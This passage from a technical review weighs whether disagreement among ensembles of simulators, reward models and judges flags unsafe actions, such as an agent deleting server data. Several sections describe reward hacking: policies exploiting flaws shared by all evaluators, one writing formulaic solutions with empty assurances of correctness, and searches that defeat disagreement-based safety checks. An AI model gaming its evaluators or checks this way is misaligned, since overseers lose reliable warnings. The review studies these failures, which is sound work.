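Using different models instead of sampling one model repeatedly helps a good deal, but choosing them from different families adds at most 0.13 of an independent model in these comparisons. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel was equivalent to 1.93 independent judges, less than the 2.09 expected from seven judges with the original average correlation. Zerhoudi found much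 the same with simulated survey respondents. For differences between countries, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.88 with one model per pretraining family, compared with 0.87 without that restriction.

Changing the prompt or the sampling settings did even less to lower the correlation. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or sampling more randomly changed the average correlation among Kohli's judges by less than 0.01. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46.

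Goel and colleagues looked at Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design behind most language models, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse either. Pretraining seems to matter more for reward models, since Afrin and Shihab cite evidence that ensembles work better when their members already differ before fine-tuning.

Mixing strong and weak models looks more promising. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the leading companies' judges and the open-weight judges shared fewer errors across the two groups than within each group. The drawback is lower accuracy. Chen tested all 455 combinations of three models from a pool of 15, and on the harder benchmark the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three. An agent could avoid this loss by acting on its best simulator's predictions and using the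 weaker simulators only to flag possible errors, but it would have to tolerate more false alarms.

All these studies compared finished models, which differ in many ways at once. None trained otherwise identical models on deliberately different data, so they can't show how much of the shared error comes from the data.

### The little evidence from learned simulators

Singh compared a learned simulator's original ensemble, whose five members share a trunk, with five complete networks trained separately. After a hundred simulated steps, the ratio of error to spread was half as large for the separate networks.

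The comparison used only four independent test runs, and the separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total. With equal capacity, the improvement was 1.8-fold, too small to distinguish from noise in this test. Separate training also does not remove errors caused by the networks' design. If none of the five architectures can represent some feature of the robot's motion, every network will get it wrong.

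Singh doesn't report error correlations, but anyone with recorded outcomes can estimate one from the earlier formulas. Let R be the mean squared error of the ensemble's average prediction divided by the mean disagreement D. If the members have equal error variance, then

ρ = [(J − 1)R − 1]/[(J − 1)(1 + R)].

Separate training can bring the spread of an ensemble much closer to its error while adding little independence. Suppose the typical error of five simulators is four times their typical spread. Then R = 16, ρ = 0.93 and the five are equivalent to 1.06 independent simulators. If separate training halves the ratio of error to spread, R falls to 4 and ρ to 0.75, but the five are still equivalent to only 1.25 independent simulators.

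Simulators trained separately on the same records can also share errors in some situations but not others. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), for instance, disagreement among five simulators with different random seeds ranked errors well only near the training data.

### Information that no model receives

Different data, pretraining or architecture can't supply a fact that is missing from every simulator's input. Let x be everything the simulators can observe about an action, and let m(x) be the average true safety of all actions that look like x. Simulator j's error is then

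s_j(x) − q = [s_j(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − q].

Only the first bracket depends on the simulator, and better or more varied models can change it. The second is therefore the same for every ensemble member and cancels out when their disagreement is calculated.

In the server example, suppose 98 of 100 directories with names like "index_cache" are disposable and have a true safety of 1. The other two hold live data and have a true safety of 0.05. The average is 0.98, so if a simulator is given only the name, the best score it can give each directory is 0.98. For the two live directories, that score is too high by 0.93. All four simulators could therefore be as accurate as their input allows and still agree on the deletion.

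*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) used three language models from different developers to decide how bets on real events should be settled. The models' errors had correlations of at least 0.53, typically because the evidence they retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated a panel of three reviewers that needs two votes to decide. The panel failed on 0.4% of unsafe tasks under normal conditions and on 99.6% when a faulty observation reached all the reviewers. The fault made individual reviewers fail more than 90% of the time, so voting could hardly have helped. The result illustrates how a shared fault can make reviewers fail together, but it doesn't show how common such faults are.

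Giving the members different information can help when using different models can't. Suppose one of the four simulators also receives a list of the programs that have files open in the directory, and it scores the deletion at 0.05 while the others stay at 0.98. The mean falls to 0.75 and the spread rises to 0.40. The agent then clears the package manager's downloads instead, even if all four simulators are copies of the same model.

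## Whether disagreement still ranks errors away from the training data and over long rollouts

Simulators whose errors differ help an agent only if they disagree about the actions a planner selects, and those actions are often unlike the training data. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) explains that the favourable errors a search selects for can be rare in the training data. A planner also simulates many steps in a row, called a rollout. After the first step, each prediction starts from an earlier prediction instead of an observation.

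Disagreement might stop tracking error away from the training data or over long rollouts. The evidence is direct because all of it comes from learned simulators used for control. Most of these simulators convert each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict the next list instead of the next image. The studies measure prediction error or task success, not safety.

### Familiar and unfamiliar actions

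In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis tested five predictors of a simulated two-legged runner, each trained from different random starting weights. Given the same action sequences, each predicted the latent state five steps later. They shared a fixed image encoder, so they could disagree only about how the scene would change. Vakalis then ran the actions in the physics engine and compared the spread of the predictions with their errors.

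Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with error (95% interval 0.635 to 0.719) when the situations and actions came from a policy for the task, but only 0.027 (−0.029 to 0.080) when they came from random behaviour. If disagreement and error were jointly normal, the one of two random test cases with more disagreement would have the larger error about 74% of the time at the first correlation and 51% at the second, compared with 50% by chance. Lu, Ball and colleagues saw a much smaller drop for a similar runner on policies that had exploited the simulator.

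Random behaviour changes both the situation a prediction starts from and the actions that follow. To separate the two effects, Vakalis used a four-by-four grid that varied how far the situation and the planned actions each departed from what was usual for the task policy. Both kinds of departure had a detectable effect of their own, weakening the correlation between disagreement and error. The data didn't settle whether each makes the other's effect worse. Even in a familiar situation, then, disagreement is a weaker guide to error if the search chooses unusual actions.

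The predictors can disagree strongly about every random action even when the correlation between disagreement and error is near zero. In the earlier model with an error scale t, disagreement ranks errors only because t differs between actions. If all random actions are about equally unfamiliar, t is nearly constant and the ranking disappears. On the server, high disagreement about all twenty candidates would still be a reason to stop and inspect the disk, but it would not help the agent choose among them.

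### The same signal in two other simulators

Some planners penalize distance from the training data as well as disagreement. Vakalis combined the two in one score that weighted the percentile of the disagreement and a distance in latent space equally. For the original five predictors, this score ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone, with a correlation 0.024 higher.

Vakalis then applied the same formula, without refitting it, to two other simulators of the runner, using three separately trained copies of each. One, TD-MPC2, learns partly from rewards, and the other, LeWorldModel, learns from video without any information about the task. The table gives each signal's rank correlation with the error after five steps.

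| Signal | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement alone | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| Distance from the training data alone | 0.521 | 0.140 |
| Equal mix of the two | 0.756 | 0.388 |

Adding distance made the ranking slightly worse in both simulators, by 0.020 and 0.028. Both 95% intervals exclude zero, and the ranking also got worse for each of the three copies of LeWorldModel when they were tested separately.

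These results support using disagreement as the default signal for ranking errors. It worked without adjustment in two simulators with different training methods, whereas distance from the training data was a much weaker signal. Jeong and colleagues likewise found that distance was almost useless for predicting where an agent would do badly. Engineers who want to add a distance term should first check that it helps in their simulator.

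Even as the default signal, disagreement can still be weak. At a correlation of 0.417, and under the same assumption as before, the one of two cases with more disagreement has the larger error only about 64% of the time. All the tests used a single task and simulated only five steps.

The correlations in the table may also overstate how well disagreement separates competing actions, because they pool familiar and unfamiliar cases. For example, if half of the test cases are unfamiliar, and each of those has more disagreement and a larger error than every familiar case, the rank correlation over all cases is 0.75 even if disagreement and error are unrelated within each half. A planner compares actions from the same situation, many of which may be about equally unfamiliar. Landesberg found the same weakness in a language-model judge's scores.

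For the original five predictors, error meant the difference over all features of the latent state, which can be small even when the error in the one quantity that matters is large. Vakalis found such a case in LeWorldModel. The predicted and real changes in the latent state pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 (1 means identical directions). But the part of the predicted change that encoded the runner's speed pointed in almost the wrong direction and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. The simulator predicted an action's effect on speed less accurately than a forecast of no change. Disagreement over the whole latent state could be low in such a case.

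### How a long rollout returns to familiar states

Five steps is a short rollout for a planner. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied 50-step rollouts in Dreamer, a widely used method that trains a policy inside a latent simulator. The study used four control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, running with two different bodies, and hopping), with five training runs on each.

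To measure disagreement, Berger and colleagues trained five additional networks to predict the next latent state from the current one. At each step of a rollout produced by Dreamer's own simulator, they recorded how much the five networks' predictions differed. To measure error, they trained a decoder that turns latent states into body positions, ran the rollout's actions in the physics engine, and compared the real positions with the decoded ones.

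In each training run, rollouts started from the ten states with the least disagreement (familiar) and the ten with the most (unfamiliar). Error built up over both kinds of rollout. Disagreement stayed low throughout the familiar rollouts. In the unfamiliar ones it began high and quickly fell to the same level, although the simulated body was no longer where the real one would have been. When the simulator received a new camera image before every prediction, the initial error shrank instead.

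Berger and colleagues explain the fall in disagreement as a drift back to familiar states:

1. The rollout reaches a latent state that was rare in training, and the five networks disagree about what comes next.
2. The simulator has little data on such states, and its next predictions move toward states that were common in training.
3. From there on, every step resembles the training data, so the networks agree again.
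4. The real body, given the same actions, made no such move. The gap between the simulated and the real trajectory remains.

A short identity shows why the networks miss the gap. Let x_t be the real state and z_t the simulated one after the same t actions. Let f be the true dynamics and g the simulator, and suppose both are deterministic. Then

z_{t+1} − x_{t+1} = [g(z_t) − f(z_t)] + [f(z_t) − f(x_t)].

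The first bracket is the new error made at this step, and the second is the effect of already being in the wrong state. All five networks start from the same z_t, so their disagreement can reflect only the new error. Once z_t is a state well covered by the training data, the new error is small, but the effect of being in the wrong state can stay as large as before.

The same thing could happen on the server. Suppose the agent simulates ten commands, and the first stops a service that is missing from all the simulators' training data. Their predictions for that command have a spread of 0.29. The simulation continues from the most commonly predicted outcome, in which the service restarts by itself, and the spread for each of the other nine commands is 0.01. The average spread is then 0.038, lower than for a plan of ten ordinary commands with a spread of 0.04 each. Scoring each plan by its largest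 spread would correct this ranking, but it would not help with the rollouts that began in familiar states, where error grew while disagreement stayed low at every step.

The drift also inflated predicted rewards. Over rollouts from 1,000 random starting states in each training run, the simulator predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the physics engine. Berger and colleagues suggest this happens because the familiar states are often those of successful behaviour, which is plausible since Dreamer's training data come from an agent that improves as it learns. In this kind of simulator, a plan that fails could therefore have both high predicted reward and high ensemble agreement.

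### How strong the evidence for drift is

Berger and colleagues plot error, disagreement and excess reward but give no summary numbers, so the direction of these results is clearer than their size. Part of the fall in disagreement may come from how the starting states were chosen, because states picked for extreme disagreement tend to be followed by less extreme ones, whatever the simulator does. This effect can't explain why error kept growing while disagreement was low.

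The excess reward could also be another instance of the optimizer's curse, which can occur without any drift. Dreamer trains its policy to maximize predicted reward, so the policy may have learned to choose actions whose reward the simulator overestimates. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

The evidence for the drift comes from two-dimensional plots of latent states from the best training run on each task. Berger and colleagues call these observations, not definitive findings. Vakalis found partial support for the drift over five steps. For different action sequences, the five original predictors gave end states that were closer together than the real ones and that moved toward the training data. But the results did not meet all the conditions Vakalis had set in advance for this kind of drift.

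Simulators that predict physical state directly, such as joint angles and speeds, seem to fail more visibly. Their errors lead the rollout into states unlike any in the training data, where predictions get even worse and the ensemble members disagree more. Berger and colleagues illustrate this with an ensemble for a two-legged runner whose rollout became unstable after an unfamiliar start. Their comparison is qualitative and uses a different version of the task, but it fits Singh's finding that disagreement tracked error closely over long simulated runs of a four-legged robot. Most of the early evidence for disagreement penalties, including that of Yu and colleagues, also comes from simulators of physical state, so it may not carry over to simulators that work from images.

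Some planners already rely on disagreement over long latent rollouts. In *ELVIS*, Du, Song and colleagues (2026) use a Dreamer-type simulator and several networks that estimate the future reward from each simulated state. The planner adds a multiple of the networks' disagreement to their average estimate. Where this sum is high, the planner gives less weight to the simulated steps that follow and more to the average estimate. Du and colleagues report better results than Dreamer and TD-MPC2 on fourteen visual control tasks. These results don't show that disagreement marked the unreliable steps, because the sum is also high for states that all the networks rate highly.

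### Planners that search against disagreement

The experiments by Vakalis and by Berger and colleagues tested unusual actions and long rollouts, which search produces, but neither had a planner search for actions with low disagreement. This omission matters because good predictions on ordinary data don't guarantee good plans. In the navigation experiment described earlier, Wang's three-member ensemble had a lower prediction error than a single learned simulator, yet the planner did worse with the ensemble.

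Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, added a disagreement penalty to a planner. The planner draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. On a task in which the agent must go through a door to reach a goal, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling.

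Tian and colleagues took problems the search had already solved and compared plans that still worked with plans that had stopped working. Distance from the training data separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. With one exception, the predicted end of every failing plan was as close to the training data as a real image is. Search had thus produced the same kind of error that Berger and colleagues saw in long rollouts, where the prediction resembled the training data but the outcome was wrong.

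Penalizing disagreement among five predictors raised final success from 39% to 61%. A different check reached 76%. It uses a small network to infer how far the agent moved between consecutive predicted states, and it penalizes plans whose actions don't add up to that movement.

The failures came from the training data, where the recorded positions changed by only half as much as the images showed, so the simulator underestimated how far an action moves the agent. Retraining on corrected positions raised success to 82%, so the disagreement penalty, at 61%, closed about half of the gap between the faulty simulator and a corrected one. The five predictors probably all learned from the same faulty records and so shared the error that the search exploited. Their disagreement could still help because the failing plans used unusually large actions, for which the predictors' individual errors may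 also have been larger. This explanation is untested because Tian and colleagues don't report how well disagreement separated failing plans from working ones.

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues measured how strongly such predictors' errors correlate on the candidates that matter most, the best tenth in each situation as judged by real outcomes. For copies of a simulator trained identically except for the random seed, the correlations were between 0.72 and 1. By the earlier formula, three such copies are equivalent to at most 1.23 independent simulators. Training each copy by a somewhat different method lowered the correlation in all six comparisons, to between 0.68 and 0.87.

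The disagreement penalty tested by Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues had mixed effects. In a single choice from a fixed set of 128 candidates, averaging the three copies' costs closed a median of 2.2% of the gap between choosing with one copy and choosing by real outcomes. Adding the penalty reduced this to 1.6%, and doubling its weight reduced it to 0.7%. But when the planner used the penalty throughout its search on the block-pushing task, success rose from 90.8% with averaging alone to 92.0%. Averaging and the penalty therefore each contributed about half of the previously described gain over a single copy. The researchers tested the penalty throughout the search on only one task, and the 1.2-point difference could be chance.

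Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop Thinking*, tested a measure of disagreement that takes less compute than an ensemble. They ran one simulator four times with random parts of the network switched off and penalized the variance of the predicted end states. Over 5,000 episodes per setting, the best penalties raised success by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points on three tasks. On a fourth, navigation between two rooms, every penalty they tried reduced success, by as much as 13.4 points. On block pushing, a light penalty helped but a heavy one reduced success by 4.5 points.

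Rising disagreement was no better as a signal to stop searching. Zhang and colleagues had the planner stop once disagreement among its best candidates exceeded 1.3 times the lowest level so far. On block pushing, the rule ended productive searches early, and success was 69%, compared with at least 92% without it. On a cube-moving task, where searching longer made results worse, the strictest version of the rule recovered only part of the loss.

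In the same study, Zhang and colleagues also tested goals outside the training data. They removed all training episodes that entered one corner of the two-room world, then set goals in that corner. The disagreement penalty raised success by 20 points with one set of training data but lowered it by 4 points with another. Updating the simulator on what happened as the agent moved was more reliable, raising success by 15 to 19 points with both sets. However, an agent can't use this method to check an irreversible deletion beforehand, because the updates come only from actions already taken.

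## What happens to ensembles as the search gets stronger

Penalizing disagreement sometimes helped the robot planners and sometimes hurt them, possibly because the amount of search differed. A light search may mostly find actions that one simulator overrates, while a heavy search has more chances to find an action that all of them overrate. Work on language models has tested very heavy search, including thousands of training steps against an ensemble.

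Most of this evidence is indirect. It comes from language-model judges and from reward models, which learn from comparisons of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers train chatbots to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. If they train too long, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimization.

### Three strengths of search

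The weakest search picks the best of K candidates from a fixed source. The source proposes candidates without regard to their scores, so a rare candidate stays rare. If the source proposes action a with probability p(a), the search can select a only when a is among the K candidates. Therefore

P(a is selected) ≤ K·p(a).

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 on the server is a deletion that all the simulators overrate. With K = 20, the agent selects such a deletion in at most 2% of its searches. With K = 12,500, the candidates almost certainly include one.

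Training a policy against the scores removes this limit, because each training step makes the policy more likely to propose high-scoring outputs. A flaw that appeared in one of 1,000 proposals can come to appear in most of them.

Researchers measure how far a search has moved from its source with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the selected outputs have the same distribution as the source's outputs. Choosing the best of K candidates gives a divergence of at most log K − (K − 1)/K, which is 2.0 for 20 candidates and 8.4 for 12,500. Training often produces a much larger divergence.

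The third kind of search includes the warning signal in its objective, for example through the disagreement penalties described earlier. An agent can search this way when picking the best of K candidates or when training a policy. Lower disagreement raises an action's score, so the search favours any action on which all ensemble members make the same optimistic mistake.

### The first tests with reward models

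Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles under best-of-K selection and training. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgment and labelled pairs of answers. They trained five smaller reward models on the same labels, each with a different random seed. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

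The five models then guided the search, and the large model scored the results. The researchers compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance, which makes disagreement part of the objective.

When the search picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final score by about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels and by about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the true score eventually fell as the number of candidates grew if the search ranked answers by the ensemble's mean score, but not if it used the ensemble's lowest score or penalized variance.

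The larger gain with noisy labels fits the earlier mathematics. Random labelling mistakes have no common direction, and networks trained from different seeds probably fit them differently. Much of the resulting error would then be specific to each member, so averaging would reduce it and disagreement would reveal it.

Over-optimization was harder to control during training. Coste and colleagues trained a language model for 3,000 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Using the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point prevented it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be twenty times as large, and the final answers were clearly worse. The ensemble therefore let the policy move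 further from its starting point, but the policy still needed some limit.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested an ensemble that needs less compute, a single network with three output heads. Ordinary PPO again raised the true score and then lowered it, and using the three heads reduced the decline. This suggests that ensemble members can make some different errors even when they share most of their network.

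Both studies used a larger reward model as the measure of true quality. In the study by Coste and colleagues, that model also labelled the training data. Apart from the random flips, the labels therefore matched its scores and had none of the systematic bias that human labels can contain and that all five ensemble members could learn.

### Different pretraining seeds and shared flaws

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. They also tested how ensemble members should differ. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

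On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For the largest size on one summarization task, average accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when search used one reward model to pick the best of several answers, models from other pretraining runs rated its choice much lower than it did. Models from the same pretraining run rated the choice higher than the others did, so they shared more of its errors.

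Disagreement also grew when the researchers trained a policy against one reward model. The models' rankings of the policy's outputs became less similar, especially when the KL penalty was small and the models came from different pretraining runs. This supports using disagreement to detect when a search exploits a single model.

Having the search optimize an ensemble's combined score is a harder test of the ensemble. On the same summarization task, the researchers used a larger reward model to compare the selected summary with one from the original policy. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time when the search used a single reward model, 87.3% with five that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and 90% with five from different pretraining runs.

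During policy training, the score from the larger reward model sometimes fell while the training objective kept improving. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs. A separate language model, which had not learned from the same preference data, detected more of these declines. The larger reward model probably missed some errors because it shared them with the ensemble.

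Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for flaws that every member of the pretraining ensembles rewarded. They found five.

| Task | Before training against the ensemble | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | About 8% of answers in the human data were lists, whether people preferred or rejected them | About 50% of answers were lists |
| Summaries of forum posts, length | People slightly preferred longer summaries | Summaries were twice as long |
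| Summaries of forum posts, copying | People slightly preferred more copying | The overlap with the original post doubled |
| News summaries scored for factual accuracy, length | Summaries had their ordinary length | Summaries quickly became much shorter |
| News summaries scored for factual accuracy, detail | Summaries included numbers where relevant | Far fewer summaries included numbers |

A change in format does not prove lower quality, and some users may like lists. The news summaries are the clearest case of exploitation, because a summary that claims less contains fewer errors and can score well for accuracy while telling the reader less. Safety simulators could have a similar flaw if they rated an action as safe because its description included little about what might go wrong.

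The five members agreed on these outputs because they had all extended the same pattern beyond the data. The earlier straight-line example shows how this can happen. At ten standard deviations from the centre of the data, lines fitted to 100 records had a spread of 1.0, while lines fitted to 10,000 records have a spread of only 0.10. Suppose quality rises with length at a slope of 1 but levels off at three standard deviations. At ten, the lines all predict about 10, but the true quality is 3. The error is about 7, or seventy times the spread, and more data from the ordinary range would reduce the spread but not the error.

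### Picking the best of 32 with five judges

Afrin and Shihab tested best-of-K selection against an exact measure of quality, which was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school mathematics problems, and five judges scored every answer. The researchers used 200 problems to set up the scoring rules and kept the other 120 for the test.

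On the test problems, the mean of five judges overstated the selected answer's quality substantially less than a single judge did on average, by 0.107 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). It selected a correct answer only slightly more often, by 2.8 percentage points (0.3 to 5.8).

The researchers also compared the plain mean with five other rules, including CARE, which is designed to model the biases that judges share. The counts below are calculated from the reported averages.

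| Rule | Correct answers selected in 120 problems | Difference from the mean in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 | −2.5 (−6.7 to 0.8) |
| CARE | 11 | −0.8 (−5.0 to 3.3) |
| Plain mean | 12 | – |
| Lowest score | 13 | 0.8 (−1.7 to 4.2) |
| Mean with an uncertainty penalty | 13 | 0.8 (−1.7 to 4.2) |
| Weights based on error covariance | 13 | 0.8 (−1.7 to 4.2) |

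The uncertainty penalty selected one more correct answer than the plain mean. A perfect selector would have found 44, so every rule chose a wrong answer on at least 31 problems where a correct one was available. Only the covariance weights did as well as the mean on overstatement, which implies that the penalty made overstatement slightly worse.

The penalty may still help. The interval includes a gain of 4.2 points, which would be large when the mean succeeds on only 10% of problems. The model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test contained few correct answers for a better rule to find.

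An earlier audit by Afrin and Shihab also found that adding judges reduced overstatement more than it improved quality. It used 200 test prompts and measured quality with a separate reward model. With answers from two language models, going from one judge to four reduced the overstatement by 33% and 46%, but reduced the loss from not choosing the best candidate by only 10% and 16%. The four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The comparison between one judge and four is rough because the panel of four also contained different kinds of judges.

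The smaller overstatement would help an agent that accepts any action above a fixed safety score, because fewer unsafe actions would pass. It would be much less help to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action.

### A simulator of Diplomacy with more candidates

The Diplomacy experiment by Ni and colleagues is direct evidence, because a language model simulated the results of an agent's actions. At each movement phase, a policy that imitates human players proposed up to 32 sets of orders. The simulator predicted the next board for each set, and the agent chose the set whose predicted position scored highest. Positions were scored mainly by the number of supply centres, the map locations that players compete to control.

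When the simulator did not know the other players' orders, adding candidates raised the predicted gain but not the realized gain. Poor training is unlikely to be the main reason, because this simulator had learned from 320,000 recorded board changes.

Some of the optimism came from sources other than selection. In another test, a fixed policy chose the agent's orders for ten phases inside a simulator, without searching for a high simulated score. A game counted as a success if the agent kept at least its initial number of supply centres. The table gives the success rates over 500 starting positions for a simulator trained on 20,000 board changes.

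| Information given to the simulator | Success inside the simulator | Success of the same orders in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's orders only | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| Every player's orders | 55.8% | 50.8% |

When the policy played in the real game from the start, it succeeded 65.0% of the time. The simulator that was given only the agent's orders was therefore too optimistic by about 18 points before any search. The success rate dropped further to 41.2% partly because the agent repeated orders planned for a different board. Some of this optimism may apply equally to all candidates and leave the agent's choice unchanged.

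The experiment used one simulator at a time and no uncertainty signal, so it shows the problem but doesn't test ensembles as a remedy. Several simulators would all lack the other players' orders, but they might still disagree if each generated different orders, and that disagreement would be useful. Ni and colleagues recommend that an agent plan for a range of possible orders instead of a single guess.

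### Training a model against several evaluators

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model to solve grade-school mathematics problems without showing it the right answers. An evaluator read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". When the model acted as its own evaluator, accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching training with the true answers.

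As training continued, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write formulaic solutions with empty assurances that the answer was correct.

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and three others from different developers. This made the reward smoother, but accuracy collapsed late in training as before. The model found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators approved even though the answers were wrong.

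This reward already favoured agreement, because it averaged the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities. Suppose three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01. The ordinary average is 0.745, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 0.31. If all four had given 0.745, the reward would have been much higher. The reward also depended directly on the evaluators' confidence. Training therefore searched for answers that all the evaluators confidently approved, and it found incorrect answers that met this condition.

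Giving the evaluator some true answers helped more than adding evaluators did. In runs with a single evaluator, accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the evaluation prompts included the correct answer, and declined only slightly when 1% did. The true answers are an anchor, a measure of quality from outside the ensemble. An agent that simulates irreversible actions would need a similar anchor, such as known outcomes from a copy of the server.

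In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied which flaw a policy exploits first when it trains against a single judge. For each kind of flawed answer, they multiplied how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of their 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest product. The flaw with the highest acceptance rate was exploited first in only six.

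The result also shows that a judge can have serious flaws that a policy doesn't find quickly. The original policy produced these kinds of flawed answers only 19 times in about 175,000 attempts, and in runs without added examples it exploited none of the judge's flaws within 300 training steps. Lyu and colleagues had to make such answers more common before training so they could study the flaws.

The same reasoning seems to apply to an ensemble, although they did not test one. Suppose an answer earns a reward only if all four judges accept it, and each judge accepts each of two flaws half the time. If the judges err independently on the first flaw, all four accept it in one case out of 16. If they always err together on the second, all four accept it in one case out of two. A policy that produced both flaws equally often would earn eight times as many rewards from the second flaw and would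 probably exploit it first.

Longer training may increase this preference. In six runs, a second flaw became common after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often than the first. An ensemble that requires agreement would tend to accept most often the flaws that all its members share.

### When the search rewards agreement

Penalizing ensemble disagreement in the search objective can remove some of the errors, but it can also remove the disagreement that would have warned of the rest. Suppose the agent has to free space on a different server, and its larger search finds these three leading candidates. Each of the two directories holds the only copy of some important data.

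| Candidate action | True safety | Scores of the four simulators | Mean | Spread | Mean minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "old_snapshots" | 0.10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.069 | 0.891 |
| Delete "tmp_export" | 0.10 | 0.95, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.007 | 0.943 |
| Compress old logs | 0.91 | 0.95, 0.97, 0.93, 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.022 | 0.918 |

An agent that ranks actions by mean score selects "old_snapshots". That action has a much larger spread than the other two, so a check after the search could stop the deletion. An agent that subtracts the spread from the mean as a penalty during the search selects "tmp_export", which has the smallest spread of the three, so the same check would not flag it. If the search had not found "tmp_export", the penalty would have led the agent to compress the logs. The penalty helps until the search finds an action that all the simulators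 overrate.

Leaving disagreement out of the search objective doesn't avoid this problem if the agent searches again whenever disagreement is high. Suppose 80 of 100 searches return a safe action with low disagreement, 15 return an unsafe action with high disagreement, and 5 return an unsafe action with low disagreement. Without repeated searches, 20% of the agent's actions are unsafe. With them, the unsafe share falls to 5 out of 85, or 5.9%. Repeating the search prevents most of the unsafe actions, but all those that remain have low disagreement.

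The studies of reward models fit this account. The variance penalty that Coste and colleagues tested clearly outperformed the mean when the labels contained random noise, which probably caused many errors specific to individual members. Eisenstein and colleagues found that subtracting the standard deviation from the mean made little difference. The plain mean was usually the best rule or close to it, though the more cautious rules did slightly better on one summarization task with smaller reward models. All members shared the flaws they describe, so those flaws produced little disagreement to penalize.

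Some disagreement between reward models is also meaningless. Training on comparisons determines only the difference between two answers' scores, so a model can add any constant to all its scores for a question without changing its preferences. If one member's constant is very low, an ensemble that uses the lowest score will always use that member's, and so will work like a single model. The constants also distort the variance penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in every comparison close to zero. Simulators that predict a probability of harm have a fixed scale, but a simulator that is generally more pessimistic than the others would cause the same problem.

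These comparisons measure the quality of the selected answers. They don't show whether disagreement can still identify the bad ones after a search has optimized against it. In the example with 100 searches, the alarm reduced unsafe actions from 20% to 5.9%, and a study of quality would correctly measure that improvement. But an engineer who then relied on low disagreement to approve an irreversible deletion would get no warning about any of the remaining unsafe actions.

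## Whether a language model's repeated samples or stated confidence expose its errors

An agent with only one language model can't compare several simulators, but it can still use the other two warning signals, the model's repeated samples and its stated confidence.

Most of the evidence is indirect because it comes from models that answer questions. Some comes from tests of whether agents that carry out whole tasks act consistently or can predict their own success. Of the studies below, only *MLE-World* measures a language model's confidence in the simulated outcomes of actions.

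### Why repeated samples make a weak ensemble

Repeated samples share the model's weights, the prompt and any gap in the information it received. Suppose the agent simulates an action m times. Let p be the probability that a single simulation ends in data loss, let h be the share of the m simulations that do, and let 1 − q be the true probability of data loss. Then

h − (1 − q) = [h − p] + [p − (1 − q)].

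The first bracket is sampling noise, with variance p(1 − p)/m, so more samples reduce it. The second bracket is the model's own error, which is the same in every sample. The variation among samples depends only on p, whether or not p is correct.

In the server example, the name "index_cache" might lead the model to give data loss a probability of 1% when the true figure is 95%. Its samples would then vary exactly as much as they would for an action that really had a 1% risk. The variation shows how the model spreads probability across outcomes, and it can be small even when the model is wrong. Chen's comparison, described earlier, is consistent with this, since four samples of one model were equivalent to only 1.18 independent models.

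The spread also depends on temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. When the model is choosing between two words, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds. If one of those words leads to a harmful outcome and the model picks it 10% of the time at temperature 1, the odds fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 81, a probability of 1.2%. The samples then agree more, although the model itself has not changed. The studies of repeated sampling below used temperatures between 0.5 and 1.

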